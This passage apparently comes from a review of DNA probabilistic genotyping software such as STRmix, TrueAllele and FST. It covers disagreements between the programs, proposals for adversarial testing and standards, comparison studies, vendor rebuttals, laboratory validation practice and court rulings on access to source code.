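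Some runs, especially of FST, ended in an error or gave no result, and the team left these out of the averages. If one program failed mainly on difficult samples, its average would cover an easier set of samples than the other programs' averages. Comparing all 439 mixtures with all 1,246 non-contributors in the laboratory's set would have produced about 547,000 results, well above 336,000. The paper does not separate failed runs from comparisons the team never attempted.

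The finding about drop-out and theta is more directly useful because it involves one program and the same data. But an average LR can fall below 1 when a few contributors get extremely low LRs, even if most stay above 1. The finding matters most in cases where a laboratory could reasonably defend both settings that put the LR above 1 and settings that put it below.

The claim about race needs the most caution. Theta allows for shared ancestry, so a value that suits white Americans may be too low for a small, isolated community, and the program may falsely include people as a result. Matthews and colleagues give the example of an assault by a group of Hasidic men, where software might wrongly include another member of their community.

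The reasoning is sound, but the team inferred the risk from theta's effect and did not measure error rates by group. They could not have measured them for the contributors, because the laboratory had removed the donors' race from the data. FST also reduced the risk somewhat by calculating an LR for each of its four populations and reporting the lowest, but this does little to help a community that none of the four represents well.

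### What the team proposed

Each proposal is meant to change what someone gains or loses by finding a fault. The case for the proposals rests on the argument about incentives; the experiment did not test whether any reform would lead developers to fix more faults.

The first proposal is to run several independent programs regularly on real casework. A laboratory that uses one program may never learn that another would have given a different result, so neither the laboratory nor the vendor has anything to explain. A conflict would give them a specific sample to investigate, though it would not show which program was right.

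Such comparisons are expensive when every program has its own settings and file formats. The team therefore wants NIST to standardize what the main settings mean, how finely users can adjust them, how programs define population frequencies and how they store data. Shared standards would make testing cheaper, reduce copying errors and make it harder for a vendor to blame conflicting results on mismatched settings.

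Under the proposal, laboratories would explain in court how they chose the key settings and, where a choice was uncertain, how another value would change the LR. A laboratory that expects to show those alternatives has a reason to study them before trial. The proposal would have been useful in the Hillary case, where the result depended heavily on the analytical threshold. The team also asks who should choose each setting, since an analyst may not have enough information to do so case by case.

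Matthews and her colleagues recommend that developers test their software on many different populations to deal with unequal error rates. They expect that this will take legislation and point to the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required American companies to study and fix algorithms that produce inaccurate or discriminatory decisions. A small community has little influence over what a crime laboratory buys, so a legal duty would put pressure on developers that the market does not. The researchers also recommend giving outsiders the right to test the software and publish what they find, because developers cannot anticipate every group that might matter.

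The team strongly recommends adversarial testing. Developers who validate their own program have a reason to show that it works, and they may stop testing once they have shown it. An outside tester who earns a bounty for each fault has a reason to keep looking. Such a tester would also have gained by exposing the markers that FST dropped, which the laboratory had nothing to gain by announcing.

Purchasing rules for public laboratories could require openness from software vendors or give credit for it. The team's examples of openness include open source code, records of past bugs, test plans and results, and risk assessments. A vendor that kept these secret might then lose sales.

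The same rules could require an interface that lets testers run many samples by script. Most DNA programs are built for one case at a time, and the team had to write its own tools to get around this. Changing a program to run in bulk may introduce new faults, and people could then dispute whether the tester or the developer caused a bad result.

In the 2019 paper, Matthews and colleagues also argued that contracts for criminal justice software should not prevent outsiders from reviewing it or publishing their results. In the 2020 paper, Matthews and her co-authors extended this argument to software that companies use in hiring, housing and credit, where no public purchaser can demand access. They recommended lobbying to change two American laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, so that they expressly permit tests for discrimination and other unlawful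 practices. Without that permission, researchers may face legal risk for reporting the faults they find.

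## How have the vendors, other scientists and the courts responded?

STRmix's developers have responded to Matthews mostly on whether defense experts need to read a program's source code. Buckleton and colleagues examine the FST data from the 2019 paper, but they cite the 2020 paper only once, as one of three works that treat code review as necessary to a defense. They do not discuss the 2020 paper's experiment, its argument about incentives or its proposals. In its 2023 and 2024 rebuttals, Cybergenetics responds to a different critic, William Thompson, who wrote about the federal drug case.

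### How faults come to light

Buckleton and his co-authors doubt that reading code finds many faults. They list 18 faults in released DNA programs, 14 of them in STRmix. Users or developers noticed three of the STRmix faults because a result looked odd, and found the other 11 by calculating intermediate results a second way. Nobody found any of the 18 by reading code, or any of the STRmix faults through a court case.

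Publishing the code did not help much in finding errors either. Lab Retriever, an open-source program, treated any drop-out probability below 5% as if it were 5%. Buckleton's group and one of the program's developers found this by testing the simplest possible case, a clean sample from one person. The group also struggled to see an error in EuroForMix, even after its developer pointed them to the lines containing it.

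The list is weaker evidence against code review than it looks. It counts the faults people found by each method without accounting for how hard they looked, and few outsiders have been able to read the code of commercial DNA software. The developers call their sample non-random and accept that a reader could have found the undisclosed function in FST, because a comment in the code described it.

The eleven faults found by repeating calculations partly support Matthews, since a single result had not revealed them. But the repeat calculations followed STRmix's own model, so a mismatch meant an error, whereas two programs with different models can disagree even when neither has a bug.

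Despite their doubts, Buckleton and his co-authors believe that defendants should have access to code review, but they dispute the conditions. Some defense experts want to review the code at their own desks, with no time limit and no personal penalty for accidental disclosure. The developers' lawyers regard those terms as no protection. STRmix offers supervised reading of the code under a nondisclosure agreement. It also lends defense experts a working copy of the program, with manuals, for a renewable 60 days. The working copy is probably more useful for finding faults, although an expert who finds one may still need the code to explain it. Matthews and her colleagues also wanted testers to be free to publish, which a nondisclosure agreement could prevent, depending on its terms.

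### Does a disagreement show that a program is wrong?

Buckleton and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which applies to any comparison of programs. In their study of EuroForMix and STRmix, they grant that a large difference between results casts doubt on at least one program, but argue that only calibration can show which program is reliable, if either is.

Tim Kalafut, Buckleton and two other scientists make the same point in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*, with an analogy they credit to Charles Berger. If two weather forecasters disagree, a listener learns only that forecasts can differ. It would be more useful to know that one forecaster had been right on 90% of the last 1,000 days and the other on 50%.

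The objection is sound for a court that has to choose between two numbers. Matthews could answer that a disagreement still helps investigators decide where to look, because someone who sees only one program's result has little reason to check how reliable that program is. For example, researchers in the EuroForMix study started from a difference between two programs, traced it to a statistical method and concluded that EuroForMix was poorly calibrated for LRs just above and below 1. Checking calibration also requires test samples that resemble the one in the case. If a laboratory has none, a conflict between programs may be its only warning of a problem.

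A third program does not necessarily show which of two conflicting results is correct. In the extreme four-person mixture where EuroForMix included a fictional person and STRmix excluded him, a program called HMC also excluded him, with an LR of about 460 million in favor of exclusion. But HMC uses nearly the same biological models as STRmix, so its agreement helps to show that EuroForMix's statistical method caused the conflict but is weaker evidence that those models are correct.

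Other scientists have given disagreement between programs more weight. NIST's 2021 draft review, which Buckleton and his co-authors quote, advised that judgments of reliability "will be helped by comparing LR assessments from multiple systems." In Germany, scientists who advise on DNA evidence found that LRs from four programs differed by a factor of up to 10,000 for the same samples. Partly for that reason, they recommended calling any LR below one million inconclusive.

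Under that rule, STRmix's final result in the Hillary case, which Kalafut and his co-authors put at about 300,000, would have counted as inconclusive. The rule makes a defendant's fate less likely to depend on which program the laboratory bought. But if a laboratory applied it to exclusionary results, it could hide evidence that helps the defendant. Buckleton's group raises this concern about a similar Dutch minimum of 10,000 and insists that laboratories must report exclusionary evidence.

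### Direct comparisons of TrueAllele and STRmix

Unlike the 2020 paper, two later studies ran TrueAllele and STRmix. Both used DNA mixtures from known people, which made it possible to count wrong answers as well as differences between the two programs' results.

The Hillary case prompted the first study, a master's thesis. In *TrueAllele® and STRmix™*, Orozco (2023) ran 36 mixtures through two versions of STRmix. A laboratory in Kern County, California, had already analyzed them with TrueAllele. The set included nine mixtures each of two, three, four and five people's DNA. Orozco compared every mixture with ten people's profiles, making 360 comparisons. A likelihood ratio (LR) of at least 10,000 counted as an inclusion, an exclusionary LR of at least 10,000 counted as an exclusion, and anything between was inconclusive.

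| Mixtures | Program | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two to four people | STRmix 2.5 | 217 | 52 | 1 |
| Two to four people | STRmix 2.6 | 211 | 58 | 1 |
| Two to four people | TrueAllele | 202 | 68 | 0 |
| Five people | STRmix 2.6 | 27 | 63 | 0 |
| Five people | TrueAllele | 50 | 40 | 0 |

These results depend on the analyst entering the right number of contributors. When Orozco entered one too many, TrueAllele falsely included one person, the only false inclusion in the study.

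Both STRmix versions gave their wrong answer for the same person, who had contributed to a three-person mixture. TrueAllele gave him an LR of about 170 billion in favor of inclusion, while STRmix gave an LR of zero. At one marker, STRmix had misclassified a stutter peak as one of his alleles. That made his real profile impossible there, and a zero at one marker makes the whole LR zero. Orozco concluded that analysts must still check what the software has done.

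In the thesis, Orozco found no statistically significant difference between the programs' LRs for known contributors. Like the 2020 paper's F statistic, that test compares averages, so it can miss a conflict as extreme as this one. Orozco did not run it for non-contributors, because most of those results did not meet the test's assumptions.

TrueAllele did better with five-person mixtures mainly because it excluded 21 of 46 non-contributors, while STRmix excluded only one. But some of the TrueAllele runs used twice as many sampling steps, which Orozco suggests may explain the difference. The comparison therefore cannot show that TrueAllele's model is better for such mixtures.

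Scientists at Virginia's state forensic laboratory did the second study. In *A tale of two PG systems*, Greenspoon, Schiermeier-Wood and Jenkins (2024) made 152 comparisons using 48 mock casework samples from two to four people. The programs agreed about 91% of the time on whether the evidence supported inclusion, did not support it or was inconclusive. They differed in the other 14. In 12 of these, one program's result was inconclusive, and in the remaining two the programs gave opposite conclusions. Two of the three scientists had earlier published a TrueAllele study with Perlin, though they report no conflict of interest.

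The programs agreed less closely when a person had contributed less than 100 trillionths of a gram of DNA, roughly the amount in 16 cells. Greenspoon and colleagues attribute the differing conclusions mainly to the data each program received, since TrueAllele used peaks down to 10 rfu and STRmix used only those above the laboratory's higher threshold. When they reran seven of the mixtures in STRmix at 10 rfu, its LRs for people who had left little DNA moved closer to TrueAllele's.

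Opposite conclusions were rare in Virginia, at about 1% of comparisons, but that rate may not apply to the cases that reach court. The disputed DNA in the Hillary case was less than a tenth of the amount at which agreement had already weakened.

### The dispute over the federal drug case

Thompson set out to explain why STRmix's exclusionary figure in this case was only 24 when TrueAllele's was over a million. The defendant had asked for the DNA test, and Thompson advised the prosecutors, who tried to keep the results out of court. Kalafut and his co-authors knew of no earlier case of prosecutors trying to suppress evidence from this kind of software. The case ended in a plea agreement after the prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge.

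Thompson compared the programs' results marker by marker. Modest differences at many markers can multiply into an enormous overall difference. He traced the gap to different thresholds, modeling methods and estimates of each person's share of the DNA. He also criticized the way TrueAllele assigned LRs at some markers as "ad hoc". He concluded that laboratories should test these programs on known samples that closely resemble the evidence, and that both vendors' results are often presented to courts in misleading language.

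Both vendors replied that different inputs should produce different outputs, and Perlin and colleagues cited their reruns of STRmix at lower thresholds as evidence. Both vendors also found a mistake in Thompson's breakdown. He had compared the weights the programs give to possible profiles, but STRmix's weight is the probability of the data if a profile is right, while TrueAllele's is the probability that a profile is right given the data. The mistake weakens part of his explanation but does not affect the gap between the final LRs.

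Perlin and his co-authors also answered the "ad hoc" charge. They say TrueAllele's minimum LR came from a validation study of how missing alleles affect the results. They add that TrueAllele gave two profiles probabilities of about 0.0002 each, not zero as Thompson had thought.

Cybergenetics (2023) concluded in a conference poster that both programs were right, given their different methods and data. That is possible, but a court would still need to know whether the extra peaks TrueAllele used were reliable enough to justify the larger figure. Matching the programs' inputs does not show whether they were.

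Thompson also recommended that analysts repeat borderline analyses with other thresholds and numbers of contributors. The STRmix group strongly disagreed, arguing that a laboratory sets its threshold in advance, when it validates its equipment, and that changing it during a case encourages the analyst to look for a preferred result. Two thresholds and two possible numbers of contributors give four LRs. Reporting an upper bound, a lower bound and a best estimate for each would make twelve, with no way to tell from the numbers which is right.

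This objection is also relevant to the proposal by Matthews and her co-authors that laboratories tell courts how other reasonable settings would change a result. A laboratory could reduce the risk of shopping by choosing the alternative settings before seeing any case data and reporting all the results. The court would then know whether the conclusion depended on a disputed setting, though not which LR was best.

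One of Thompson's smaller criticisms may have led to an improvement. Laboratories often report the lower bound of an LR to be cautious. But when the LR is below 1, the lower bound is the most extreme figure and overstates the case for exclusion. Kalafut and his co-authors confirmed that STRmix gave users only the lower bound and said they were considering adding the upper one.

The exchange with Cybergenetics was more hostile. Cybergenetics' *Response to Thompson article in the Journal of Forensic Sciences* (2023) accused Thompson of preparing a partisan report for the prosecutor. Thompson replied in *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* (2023) that no such report existed. He refused to debate the company's 103-page critique but offered to answer a letter in the journal. Cybergenetics said that by refusing to respond, he conceded that his article had no scientific merit.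 The journal published a letter from Perlin and two co-authors in 2024 and also printed a response from Thompson.

### Testing by the laboratories

Thompson and the STRmix group at least agree that people should use tests on known samples to decide how far to trust a program. Laboratories do much of this testing themselves through internal validation. Since 2020 they have had an American standard for such validation, ASB 018, from the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences.

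Jin and colleagues compared the standard with the five validation reports they found in a voluntary public repository. All five concerned STRmix, and the researchers estimate that about 100 such reports exist. Two of the co-authors, Krane and Adams, had worked on Matthews's project and often testify about DNA software.

All five reports could pass under a permissive reading of the standard, yet none achieved its main aim, which is for validation to identify the kinds of samples on which a program fails so that the laboratory can stop using it on them. None of the laboratories set such limits. Three of the reports predate the standard, and only the Maryland State Police claims that its report meets it, so the study is better evidence of what the standard permits than of how laboratories responded to it.

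Laboratories in Palm Beach and Maryland gave STRmix the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case does not know. New York City's laboratory used its analysts' estimates when it tested version 2.7. The analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and STRmix then excluded some true contributors. The laboratory wrote that a trained analyst would notice the strange intermediate results and correct the run, but it did not test whether analysts do.

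Colorado's laboratory received its validation summary and data from ESR, the organization behind STRmix. This is nearly the opposite of the adversarial testing that Matthews and her colleagues proposed. The standard does not prevent this. Its requirements to "address" or "consider" a problem are so vague that a laboratory can comply with little or no testing.

In 2017, PCAST advised judges to check whether published studies covered samples like the one in their case. Jin and her co-authors report that federal courts excluded DNA software results in *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston* because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. But in *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted a program's compliance with standards, including the ASB's, in favor of admitting its results. That reasoning gives defendants little protection if a laboratory can comply without looking hard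 for failures.

### Access to source code in court

At least one judge has treated comparing programs as part of showing that they work. In *Wisconsin v. Troy Williams*, Judge Carolina Stark refused to admit STRmix evidence. Buckleton's group reports that she criticized the lack of comparisons with other programs' results.

Courts have more often had to decide whether the defense may see the source code. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order, together with development records such as bug reports. The prosecution had relied on published validation studies. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026), the court responded that Perlin was an author of six of the seven peer-reviewed studies and that the seventh acknowledged his professional involvement.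 The court thought it circular to use a developer's own evidence to deny the defense an independent check.

The FST affair also helped the defense in *Pickett*. It showed that published descriptions of a program can omit something the code does, which is a good reason not to rely on them alone. Tests by Matthews's team and others found that the FST function could shift results for or against a defendant, so Cen and her co-authors generalize too far when they write that it was later shown to overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

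New York's highest court, however, upheld the use of TrueAllele evidence in a murder case in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). It rejected the argument that the defendant's right to confront witnesses entitled him to the source code. A California appeals court had also refused access to the code in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* in 2015, partly because patents and published articles already described TrueAllele's method.

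Unlike in *Pickett*, courts have usually declined to order disclosure of TrueAllele's source code. They declined in 21 of the 24 proceedings Cen and colleagues found in which the parties fought over it. Courts often want a specific reason to suspect the code before they will order access, but the defense may need the code to find one. A conflicting result from a second program could provide that reason, if the defense can afford to get one.

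Legislation could spare defendants from having to argue for access to the software in each case. In 2019 Representative Mark Takano introduced the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, which would have stopped developers from citing trade secrets to deny that access and created a federal testing program for forensic software. Congress did not pass it.
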